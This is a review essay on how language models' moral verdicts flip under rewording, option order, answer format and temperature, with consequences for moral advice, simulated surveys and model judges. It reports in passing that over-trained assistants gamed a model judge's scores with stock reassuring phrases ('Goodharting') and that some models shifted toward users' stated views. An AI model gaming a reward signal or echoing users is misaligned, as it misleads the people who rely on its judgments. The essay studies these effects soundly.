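# Unstable Moral Verdicts in Language Models: Consequences for Moral Advice, Simulated Surveys and Automated Judging

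## Three proposed uses of a model's moral verdicts

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a moral verdict on almost any situation that someone describes to it. The verdict might be "wrong", "permissible" or "the narrator is at fault". Philosophers, psychologists and AI developers have proposed three uses for these verdicts: advising people on moral questions, replacing human participants' answers in moral psychology studies, and judging the conduct of other models. A difficulty for all three is that a model may give opposite verdicts on the same case when someone changes the wording, the order of the options or the form of the answer.

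Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts for *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. In one post, the narrator has often seen a girlfriend of three years suffer severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asks for a cup of Earl Grey one day, the narrator asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her out of it. She is upset, feels judged, and now doubts that she could talk about her anxiety if it came on later. The narrator asks whether it was wrong to question her.

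Three of the four models in the study answered that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", all three changed their verdict to "narrator at fault". Claude 3.7 Sonnet now called the narrator "paternalistic", and Qwen 2.5 wrote "judgmental and unsupportive".

Nothing about the tea, the anxiety or the nudge had changed. The edit did add something, namely a narrator who is sure of being right, and one can argue about whether that should count against anybody. Other edits in the study added less. In a post about an ex-boyfriend's old gaming chair, the researchers turned "I" into "the main person". In one about whether spousal love is conditional, they swapped the forum's abbreviation "AITA" for "Am I at fault". Each of these rewrites also flipped at least three of the four models. (The models date from 2024 and 2025,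 and newer ones have since replaced them, so the tea case is an illustration and no forecast of what a current model would answer.)

### Where a verdict comes from

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draw spreads. If the model gives token *i* the raw score *z_i*, then at temperature *T* the probability of that token is

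*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

A low temperature piles the probability onto the front-runner, and a high one shares it out.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the verdict on the tea case is a single draw between two labels, and that at temperature 1 the original wording gives "no one at fault" a 60% chance and "narrator at fault" 40%. At 0.4, the temperature that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, the same scores give 73% and 27%. At zero, the model always chooses the more likely label. Now suppose the reworded post reverses the odds at temperature 1, to 40% and 60%. At that temperature, two runs of the same wording disagree 48% of the time, and one run of each wording disagree 52% of the time, so the effect of the rewording is hard to distinguish from randomness. At temperature zero, those rates become 0% and 100%. Lowering the temperature reduces the randomness but makes the effect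 of the wording more pronounced.

Even at a temperature of zero, commercial services can return different answers to identical requests, as Thinking Machines, an AI company, notes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Some models no longer let users set the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, silently ignores any temperature the user supplies, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

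The prompt is everything the model receives: the case, the question, the instructions, the list of permitted answers, and the format of the reply. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva normally asked for one of five labels followed by a paragraph of explanation. In other runs they asked for the explanation first, moved the same instructions into the system message (a separate slot that developers use for standing instructions), or sent the post with no instructions. On average, these changes flipped more verdicts than edits to the post did. So two prompt variants, meaning two ways of putting the same case and question to a model, can produce different verdicts even when the story is identical.

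### The adviser

The oldest proposal, software that gives moral advice, predates chatbots of this kind. Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, imagined software that would monitor the conditions under which a person makes moral decisions, point out the person's biases and advise on the right course of action. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, developed this idea into a design in which the user supplies the moral criteria, and the software gathers the facts and reports which option meets those criteria best. For example, it could tell a diner who cares about animal welfare which restaurant to choose. Its advice about what the user ought to do is therefore always implicitly conditional on the user's own principles.

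Giubilini and Savulescu modeled the adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can consider them all at once, has no stake and no passions, and is consistent. They dropped the idea that one such observer could speak for everybody, since users differ in their principles. They kept the requirement of consistency, which they defined as giving the same output when the moral criteria, the facts selected as relevant and the type of request are the same.

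A chatbot that answers the tea post fits this design badly. The narrator supplies no principles, so the model has to fill them in, and it may not fill in the same ones for both wordings. It is less clear whether the chatbot fails the consistency test. The definition lets the output change when the adviser selects different facts as relevant, and a defender could say that the narrator's self-assurance is such a fact. But that reading makes the test loose, because an adviser that selected different facts at every rewording would pass it.

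*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), a survey of how researchers test the moral competence of language models, nonetheless treats artificial moral advisers as already in deployment. What such an adviser has to get right depends on how people take its advice. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) distinguishes two ways of learning from someone. A person who believes it is raining because a friend said so is deferring to him, and her belief is only as reliable as he is. His reliability hardly matters if he points at the window and she sees the rain for herself.

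If the tea narrator defers to the model, the narrator's conclusion depends entirely on the one verdict that their wording happened to produce. If that verdict is wrong, an opposite error given to a user who worded the question differently does not correct it. If the narrator weighs the model's reasons instead, an unstable verdict may still help, because "was I overriding an adult's choice?" is a fair question whoever raises it. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016) had already proposed such a machine, which would offer its users moral arguments drawn from theories such as Kantianism or utilitarianism.

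So the adviser owes one person either a sound answer or sound reasons. Giving sound reasons isn't necessarily easier. After the tea post was reworded, the models' explanations supported the new verdict, and a user who reads only that explanation sees only the considerations that favour it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) also points out that someone can change their mind partly because of the reasons and partly because of who gave them.

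### The simulated respondent

Moral psychologists ask people to judge described situations, but recruiting them is slow and expensive. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues asked whether a model could answer in their place. They had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 is perfect. They called the finding an anecdote and warned that any one model can act as "only a single participant". They thought models were best used for supporting work, such as trying out half-formed hypotheses and piloting questionnaire items. In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), Harding, D'Alessandro, Laskowski and colleagues replied that human subjects are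 indispensable in various ways.

Simulated respondents are model answers that a researcher collects in place of human ones. They should give each verdict as often as people do, whether or not the verdict is right. If 30% of some population would blame the tea narrator, simulated respondents should blame the narrator 30% of the time. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) require the simulation to reproduce a representative sample of participants, whereas the Turing test requires one convincing individual.

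That makes instability an odder problem for the survey than for the adviser. People's moral judgments also shift with wording, so an accurate simulation has to shift where theirs do, and by about as much. Random variation in a model's answers is no substitute for this. A model might blame the narrator in 30% of draws at temperature 1, which appears to match the population. By the formula above, lowering the temperature to 0.4 reduces that share to 11%, though people's views haven't changed. Until someone has checked the share against people's answers, it partly reflects the temperature setting.

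### The judge

The third proposal came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to avoid harm without paying people to label harmful answers. They showed a model two answers to the same request, along with a written principle such as choosing the less harmful answer, and recorded which it preferred. They used about 183,000 of these comparisons, together with human judgments of helpfulness, to train a second model that could score any answer, and then trained the assistant against those scores. Anthropic has continued the practice, and the new constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 lists rankings of possible responses among the training data that Claude itself produces. A model judge can also grade other models in testing, where its scores are used for evaluation and not for training.

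A model that judges answers during training has to rank the better answer above the worse one, but it doesn't have to measure how wrong either is. Its ranking also has to stay reliable under optimisation, because training is in effect a search for whatever scores well, including answers that score well for bad reasons. Bai and colleagues found that assistants they trained for too long became overly harsh with people who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to such requests. They called this Goodharting, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

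For this use, the kind of error matters as much as the amount. Two judges that each get one comparison in ten wrong score the same on a test of accuracy, but they can affect training differently. Random errors slow training down but give the assistant little to exploit, whereas a judge that errs whenever an answer contains a reassuring phrase teaches the assistant to write reassuring phrases. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by writing 16 principles and drawing one at random for each comparison. They found that the resulting scores were more robust than scores from a single principle.

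### Reliability and validity

Two ideas from measurement theory, reliability and validity, help to distinguish these requirements. Reliability is how closely repeated or equivalent measurements agree, and validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture.

If a person weighs 70 kilograms, a bathroom scale that reads 73 every morning is reliable but wrong. A scale that reads 66, 74, 69 and 71 is roughly right on average, but any single reading is of little use. A third scale always reads 70 on the bathroom tiles and 66 on the bedroom carpet, so someone who only uses it on the tiles will think it is perfectly reliable. A model at temperature zero can behave like the third scale, giving the same verdict whenever a prompt is repeated but a different one when the prompt is reworded.

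A model can easily be reliable without being valid. If it answered "no one at fault" to every post on the forum, its verdicts would never change under any rewording, but it would be useless as an adviser, a survey respondent or a judge. A developer's evidence that a model is stable therefore doesn't establish that its verdicts are good.

A model can also reverse many of its verdicts without any change in its accuracy, which is easier to miss. Suppose that a model gives one of two verdicts on each of 100 cases, and matches the majority of human raters on 80 of them under each of two wordings. If the 20 misses under one wording are on entirely different cases from the 20 under the other, the model has reversed its verdict on 40 cases. The two accuracy scores can't show this, so someone has to compare the verdicts case by case.

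Researchers often don't check whether a model's moral verdicts are consistent. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' or experts' answers, and 28 assessed whether the verdicts were consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions. So at least 24 papers compared verdicts with a reference standard but did not assess their consistency.

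The answer key also raises problems, which differ by use. For a survey, the natural answer key is the responses of the human population it is meant to represent. A judge's verdicts can at least be checked against the written principle it applies, or against the verdicts of people who apply the same principle. An adviser may have no answer key. Snoswell and colleagues argue that where reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct verdict to match, and they prefer to test whether a verdict falls within reasonable bounds. Reliability is easier to test in such cases, since comparing a model's two verdicts on the tea post requires no answer key.

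## How to measure whether a verdict is stable

Since a model may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, a test of stability needs a control, which is the same prompt sent again. The procedure has five steps:

1. Send the identical prompt several times and record the share of cases in which the verdict changes. This is the noise floor.
2. Change one feature of the prompt and leave everything else alone.
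3. Record the share of cases in which the verdict differs between the two prompt variants. This is the flip rate.
4. Compare the flip rate with the noise floor, without subtracting one from the other.
5. Record which way each verdict moved.

### The noise floor

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent each unedited Reddit post to each of four models three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, so its noise floor was 3.9%. The noise floor was 6.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.8% for Qwen 2.5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3.

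The repeats have to come from the same period as the reworded prompts. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. On 5 March 2026, 30% of the answers were "yes". Nine days later, with the same prompt and the same version of the model, the figure was 14%. One plausible explanation is that OpenAI had changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model itself. A researcher who measured the noise floor on the first date and tried a new wording on the second would have mistaken this change for an effect of the wording. OpenAI returns a code with each answer that identifies the server configuration, and Himmelreich recommends recording it.

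Three repeats can reveal that a case is unsettled, but not how unsettled it is. For that, van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 15 answers to each of 200 posts and computed the normalised entropy:

NE = −(1 / log *K*) Σ_k *p_k* log *p_k*

Here *K* is the number of possible verdicts and *p_k* is the share of answers that gave verdict *k*. The score is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if all the verdicts are equally common. Suppose 15 runs of the tea post give "no one at fault" 12 times and "narrator at fault" 3 times, with five verdicts available. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the three unused verdicts add nothing. With natural logarithms, the sum is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50. Dividing by log 5, which is 1.609, gives a normalised entropy of 0.31. If only two verdicts were available, the same split would score 0.72, so scores from different answer formats aren't comparable.

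The averages ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. A model would average 0.043 if its verdicts split 12 to 3 on about one post in seven and all agreed on each of the rest.

Entropy helps to predict which verdicts will flip. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's statistical model predicted that edits would flip 15 to 25% of verdicts with an entropy of about 0.05, and 35 to 55% of those at 0.4. But the correlation between entropy and flipping was modest, between 0.23 and 0.49 depending on the language model. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found that models with many borderline cases generally flipped more, although GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were exceptions. They were highly decisive on the basic scenarios and still often reversed their judgments when the researchers added emotional or consequentialist considerations. So a low noise floor doesn't guarantee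 that verdicts won't flip. Entropy also can't detect a reversal, because a model that goes from 12–3 to 3–12 has the same score before and after.

### Changing one feature

A researcher who changes two things at once can't tell which one moved the verdict. To avoid this problem, Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested pairs of statements that differ only by the word "not". In one of their 14 dilemmas, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or, in a separate run, with "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun also tried a longer pair that made the robbery a condition of saving the daughter. Because that pair changed more than the word "not", they didn't attribute its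 effects to negation alone.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made 11 edited versions of each post, in three families. Surface edits removed a sentence, altered a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Point-of-view shifts retold the post in the third person, or kept the first person and dropped the forum's jargon. Persuasion edits added a cue such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers read 100 of the edited posts and judged that the underlying conflict had survived in all of them. The flip rates were:

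| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Point-of-view shifts | Persuasion cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concluded that the effect of surface edits falls largely within the noise floor. This probably understates the effect, because the noise floor and the flip rate are counted differently. A post adds to the noise floor if any one of its three original runs disagrees with the others. It adds to the flip rate if a single run of the edited post disagrees with the majority of the original three, which is less likely to happen by chance.

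Suppose a model gives its less common verdict 10% of the time. Three runs of the same prompt will fail to agree 27% of the time, but a fourth run will disagree with the majority of the first three only 12% of the time. Whenever a case has two possible verdicts, the first rate is between 1.5 and 3 times the second. Measured the same way as the flip rate, the floor is therefore between 2.8% and 5.5%, which is below the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits. DeepSeek may be an exception, since its floor could be as high as 8.9% by this measure. Trivial edits do seem to change some verdicts, though not many. The 24.3% flip rate for point-of-view shifts is well above the floor by either measure, and 37.9% of the posts kept their verdict through every surface edit but flipped when the point of view changed.

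Subtracting the floor from the flip rate can underestimate the effect of the wording, because random variation switches some reversed verdicts back. Suppose that repetition alone changes the verdict in 10% of cases, and that an edit reverses the model's leaning in 20%. Random variation will hide a tenth of those reversals and produce flips in a tenth of the other cases, so the observed flip rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. Subtracting the floor gives 16%, when the edit actually reversed 20%. The real error could be larger, because random variation is concentrated in the close cases, which an edit is also most likely to reverse.

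A better method is to compare the observed difference with the difference that would appear if wording had no effect. Elkins and Chun took 30 answers from each of 16 models for each version of each dilemma, and measured how far the rate of endorsement moved between versions. They then simulated the experiment 2,000 times, assuming that wording had no effect. Every model moved more in the real experiment than in any of the simulations. This rules out perfect stability, but it is a weak result on its own, because with enough samples even a tiny effect would pass this test. The size of the movement varied widely between models. On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, it was 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

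### The direction of change

Elkins and Chun's results also show why the direction matters. They counted a model as endorsing the action if it agreed that the person should do it, or disagreed that the person should not. By this measure, four small open-weight models (which anyone can download, with 1 to 4 billion parameters) endorsed the action 24% of the time when the statement used "should" and 77% when it used "should not".

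The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the statements, whether the wording was "should" or "should not". As a result, adding "not" appeared to make them much more favourable to robbery and similar acts. Elkins and Chun measure this bias as *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1, where *p*₀ is the rate of agreement with "should" and *p*₁ the rate of agreement with "should not". If a model has to choose a side and does so coherently, the two rates add up to 1 and the result is zero. The small models scored −0.54, which is a strong bias towards disagreeing. Commercial models from US companies scored −0.08, and those from Chinese companies +0.16.

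An average change near zero can hide large changes in individual cases. Across all 14 dilemmas, the US models' endorsement rose only from 25% to 34% when the wording changed to "should not", but in the robbery case it rose from 40% to 98%. In the medical dilemmas, endorsement by the commercial models as a whole fell from 41% to 7%. Increases and decreases like these partly cancel in the overall figure.

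A flip rate above 50% on a two-way choice is another sign of directional bias, since a model that guessed at random would flip only half the time. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found several such rates in 50,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes, modelled on the Moral Machine experiment. LLaMA 2 mostly chose "Case 1" under the original prompt. When they relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)" and told the model never to start its answer with "I", which discourages refusals, it always chose "(B)". As a result, 97% of its verdicts flipped, almost regardless of who would die.

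Biases of this kind can look like moral values. Takemoto had earlier used these dilemmas to compare models' preferences with people's. Oh and Demberg found that, in the data Takemoto's code generated, "Case 1" spared the larger group about three times as often as the smaller one. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favor saving more lives. It would also have appeared to favor pets over humans and the old over the young, because the options were unbalanced in those respects too. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, some of the apparent preferences disappeared.

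Counterbalancing, or asking in both orders equally often, has long been routine in research on people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes it as standard practice for models too, and notes that it remains unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than people.

Direction can also make up for a missing noise floor. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a scripted user asks one of four models for advice. Each of the 200 dilemmas had one consideration for an action and one against it. In one dilemma, buying cheap goods would let a charity event go ahead on a small budget, but the goods were made in sweatshops.

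Reversing the order of the two considerations changed whether the model recommended the action in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the considerations across two messages instead of one did so in 10 to 24%. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once, at temperature zero, so nobody knows how many of these changes would have occurred if they had simply repeated the same conversation. However, when the considerations came in separate messages, all four models leaned towards whichever came second, which random variation wouldn't explain. When both came in one message, the order had no significant effect on the average judgment.

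They report the effect of the user's own opinion on a different scale, on which a model judge scored each answer from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). When the user said at the start what they thought they should do, GPT-5.4 Pro and two Gemini models moved towards that view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2 to 6.5% of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 did not move significantly. These percentages can't be compared with the 13 to 22% for order, because they measure the average size of the shift and the order figures measure the share of verdicts that changed. An average shift of 0.13 could come from small shifts in every case or complete reversals in a few, and in single cases the shift reached 1.5 points. Tennant and colleagues found that irrelevant remarks about the weather had no effect on the average judgment, but the average would also stay the same if the remarks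 changed judgments in opposite directions in different conversations.

### What counts as a different verdict

The flip rate also depends on how many verdicts the model can choose from. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva allowed five, so a move from "narrator at fault" to "everyone at fault" counts as a flip even though the narrator is still blamed. Averaged over all 11 edits, GPT-4.1 flipped on about 12% of posts and Qwen 2.5 on about 13%, but only 28% of GPT-4.1's flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, compared with 78% of Qwen's. Counting only those flips, the rates are about 3% and 10%.

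Changing the form of the answer also changed verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts, and moving the instructions to the system message flipped 22.5%. Over a larger sample of 1,200 edited and unedited posts, verdicts from pairs of structured formats matched 67.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55. Models gave the same verdict with the explanation first, with the instructions in the system message, and with no instructions at all in only 35.7% of cases.

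Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's samples don't quite support their conclusion that changes of format matter more than edits to the post. For the format test, they chose posts so that four verdicts were equally common. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts were "other party at fault", which was by far the most stable. The format test therefore contained a larger share of fragile cases and would have given higher flip rates for any kind of change.

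In the runs without instructions, 55% of verdicts flipped, but part of that figure must be sorting error. The models answered with ordinary advice, which another model then sorted into the five categories. Two people who sorted a sample of the same answers agreed on the category only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the advice blamed the narrator at all. "Narrator at fault" also fell from 38% of verdicts to 9% without instructions, a change too large and one-sided to be sorting error alone.

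Refusals can also distort the results. An earlier study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that an OpenAI reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem before answering, was more utilitarian than GPT-4o. Himmelreich repeated the test with four prompts. One of the dilemmas was the footbridge case, in which the only way to save five people is to push someone in front of the trolley. Under the original prompt, which referred to the dilemma by name, the reasoning model o3-mini answered "yes" to pushing in 2% of runs. When the prompt described the situation instead, it answered "yes" in 71%. Its refusals fell from 86% to zero, so the low figure under the original prompt mostly reflected refusals. The share of "yes" answers from o3, another reasoning model, rose from 5% to 43%.

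The original finding held for GPT-4o on the footbridge problem, where it never said "yes" to pushing under any of the four prompts, but not on the ordinary trolley problem. Under the original prompt, GPT-4o said "yes" to pulling the lever 14% of the time, mostly because it refused or gave no clear answer. That rose to 99 to 100% when Himmelreich described the situation or asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible" instead of "Should I pull the lever?". The permissibility wording also raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of "yes" answers on the footbridge problem from 7% to 92%. That change need not be an inconsistency, since an act can be permissible without being advisable.

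Forcing a yes-or-no answer avoids refusals but can misrepresent the model's position. Elkins and Chun had two people read 198 of the models' answers in full. Of the 102 classed as endorsing the action in the agree-or-disagree count, 39 (38%) were not genuine endorsements. In 25 of those, the model's reasoning opposed the action. The models had to give their decision before their reasoning, which may have contributed.

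The correction reverses the direction of the estimated effect. When groups are weighted by their number of models, the binary count puts endorsement at about 28% under "should" and 42% under "should not", while the estimates from human coding are 34% and 26%. The coded sample is small, so the fall is uncertain, but these estimates do not suggest that the word "not" made the models more favourable to the action.

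At the other extreme, a researcher can look for any contradiction in free text. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three fairly small open-weight models three related questions about each scenario, with all the questions framed within one school of ethics. They translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%. A long answer contains many statements, any of which can contradict another answer, so this measure can be high even when the overall verdict would have stayed the same.

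### Evidence of stability

Some recent results are more reassuring. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios. When a model answered the identical prompt three times, its yes-or-no verdict varied on zero to seven of the scenarios, depending on the model. Ten scenarios came in two paraphrased forms, and every model gave the same verdict to both forms at least 90% of the time.

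But ten pairs are very few. A model that flipped on 24% of paraphrases, the rate van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for point-of-view shifts, would still give matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs about a quarter of the time. The combined results are somewhat more informative. Across the five models, each tested with its reasoning mode on and off, six of 100 comparisons flipped, which is close to the 7.5% for surface edits on the Reddit posts. But all 100 used the same ten pairs, so they are not independent tests.

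In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues had six chatbots rate how wrong the behaviour was in 90 short scenarios, and repeated this for a total of five rounds, shuffling the scenarios each time. They report two measures of reliability. Cronbach's alpha, which here describes the average of all five ratings, was between 0.84 and 0.94. The intraclass correlation, which describes a single rating, was between 0.51 and 0.77. It is roughly the share of the variation that comes from differences between the scenarios rather than from repetition. The intraclass correlation is the relevant measure for someone who asks a chatbot once, because they get only one rating.

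Reliability was weakest for scenarios about loyalty and authority. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on loyalty, the intraclass correlation was only 0.05. Its ratings may still have been fairly steady, because the chatbots rated most disloyal acts as fairly mild, and when scenarios hardly differ from one another, even small random changes can outweigh the differences. More importantly, the study is evidence only about the noise floor, because Oliver and colleagues never reworded a scenario. They also instructed the chatbots to answer in line with consistent patterns of moral reasoning.

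Developers can also train a model to be more stable. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to write better moral arguments, using the model itself to judge which arguments were better. After training, reversing the order of the options flipped its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables also fell, from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it became more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem.

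### Whether reasoning helps

If a model changes its verdict because it answers too quickly, letting it reason first should help, since rereading the question would catch errors such as a misread "not". In one of Elkins and Chun's comparisons, the verdicts of Grok 4.1 with reasoning shifted 57% less between wordings than those of the version without.

Other kinds of instability persist in reasoning models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran four of them on their format test, and the overall flip rate was 19.4%, not much below the 22 to 28% between structured formats for ordinary models. QwQ-32B had the highest flip rate of the four even though it frequently rechecked its conclusions. The models tended to recheck on the same posts, and verdicts changed most on those posts. Apparently the models rechecked because a case was hard, and doing so did little to settle it. All four models that Tennant and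 colleagues tested had reasoning switched on, and all were sensitive to order.

Madur's comparison is the cleanest because it switches reasoning on and off within a single model. Turning reasoning on or off changed 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Reasoning didn't improve paraphrase agreement. If anything, it reduced it slightly, from ten of ten pairs to nine in two models. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens and Qwen3.5 used 2,639, so the difference between their scores doesn't only reflect how reasoning affects each model.

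### Why the figures differ

The studies disagree partly because they changed different things, in different models, on different cases:

| Study | Models | What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Demberg | Four open-weight models from 2023–24 | Order of two options | 19–78% |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Small Gemma 4, before training | Order of two options | 14.3% |
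| Tennant and colleagues | Four leading models from 2025–26 | Order of two considerations | 13–22% |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Four models from 2024–25 | Trivial details | 7–8% |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Four models from 2024–25 | Point of view | 17–30% |
| Madur | Five models from 2025–26 | Paraphrase | 0–10%, on ten pairs |

The first three rows all involve order, so they give some idea of the effect of model generation. In Oh and Demberg's study, the three smaller models flipped on 43 to 78% of cases, and Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, flipped on 19%. In 2026, the small Gemma 4 did slightly better than Llama 3.1 with a fraction of the parameters. This suggests progress, although the dilemmas were different. The leading models did no better than Gemma 4, but they faced a harder test, in which the considerations often arrived in separate messages and the model had already replied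 to the first. Models newer than any in the table are now in use, and anyone who plans to rely on one has to measure that model.

Case difficulty probably matters as much as the model. Oh and Demberg also gave their models choices with an obvious answer, such as whether to kill or spare pedestrians, and the models answered these accurately across prompt variants. On the real dilemmas, only 12.6% of Llama 3.1's answers stayed the same across all 16 prompts. That figure is low partly because the study used so many prompts. If every case had been equally likely to flip, the flip rates for the individual prompts imply that only about 3% of answers would have stayed the same. The instability was therefore concentrated in some of the cases.

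Madur's scenarios divide in a similar way. All five models agreed on 79 of the 100, many of them textbook cases that were almost certainly in the training data. Philosophers also dispute most of the other 21, such as the footbridge case and the torture of a suspect to find a bomb. A tester can therefore raise or lower the overall flip rate by changing the mix of cases. Separate rates for clear and disputed cases, each reported with its noise floor, are more informative.

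## Which changes of verdict are mistakes

A flip rate counts every change of verdict, including changes that a sensible adviser ought to make. If someone rewrites a post about an unpaid loan to add that the borrower has lost her job, it is reasonable for the verdict on the lender to change. One way to identify the mistakes is to show both versions to a careful reader and count the change as a mistake if she can't name a morally relevant difference between them.

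This side-by-side test doesn't require knowing the correct verdict. If a model fails it, at least one of its two verdicts rests on something irrelevant, but the test doesn't show which one.

An inventive reader can nearly always name some relevant difference between the versions, which would make the test as loose as Giubilini and Savulescu's. To make it stricter, the reader should say which way the difference should move the verdict before she learns which way it moved, and she should be willing to give that difference the same weight in other cases. The model's own explanation is no substitute for this check, because a model that has seen only one version will explain whichever verdict it gave.

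In the tea post, she would say the difference is the narrator's certainty of being in the right. But the question was whether it was wrong to query the girlfriend's choice. A reader who thinks the certainty counts should also be more inclined to blame every other narrator who sounds sure. That might be a fair way to judge someone's character, but it's an odd way to decide whether what they did was wrong.

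### Labels, order and negation

Renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", as Oh and Demberg did, doesn't change any pedestrian's claim to be spared, and neither does reversing the order of the two options. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* calls a preference for particular labels "selection bias" and a preference for particular places in the list "position bias". A verdict that changes because of either bias is a mistake on any moral theory.

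The order of considerations is harder to dismiss as irrelevant in a conversation. Suppose a user asks about buying cheap goods for a charity event, gets an answer, and only then mentions the sweatshops. Perhaps the sweatshops are what really bothers her, and a human adviser might reasonably give them more weight for that reason. Tennant and colleagues found a lean towards the later consideration when the two arrived in separate messages, and this could excuse some of it. It is a much weaker excuse when both considerations are in one message, because one of them has to come first.

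Negating a moral statement can make consistent answers look contradictory. A model that agrees with both "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store" has contradicted itself, but one that disagrees with both could consistently hold that robbing the store is optional, neither required nor forbidden. Few people think that about robbery, but it is the natural view of many everyday choices, such as whether to lend a neighbour a ladder. A tester can avoid the problem by asking in separate runs whether the act is permissible and whether it is impermissible. Exactly one of those must be true, so a model that answers "no" to both has made a mistake.

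### Inaction and the word "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for two tendencies that negated questions can make hard to tell apart. One is omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good. The other is a preference for the word "no".

Four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and 285 people from a representative US sample first answered 22 dilemmas. Nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than the people in these. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work or allow assisted suicide. In these, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

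A second study, with 474 people, used logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas. The models still preferred inaction, and most also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was reversed. People did not lean towards "no". In the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was an exception among the models. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", and the models again showed both tendencies.

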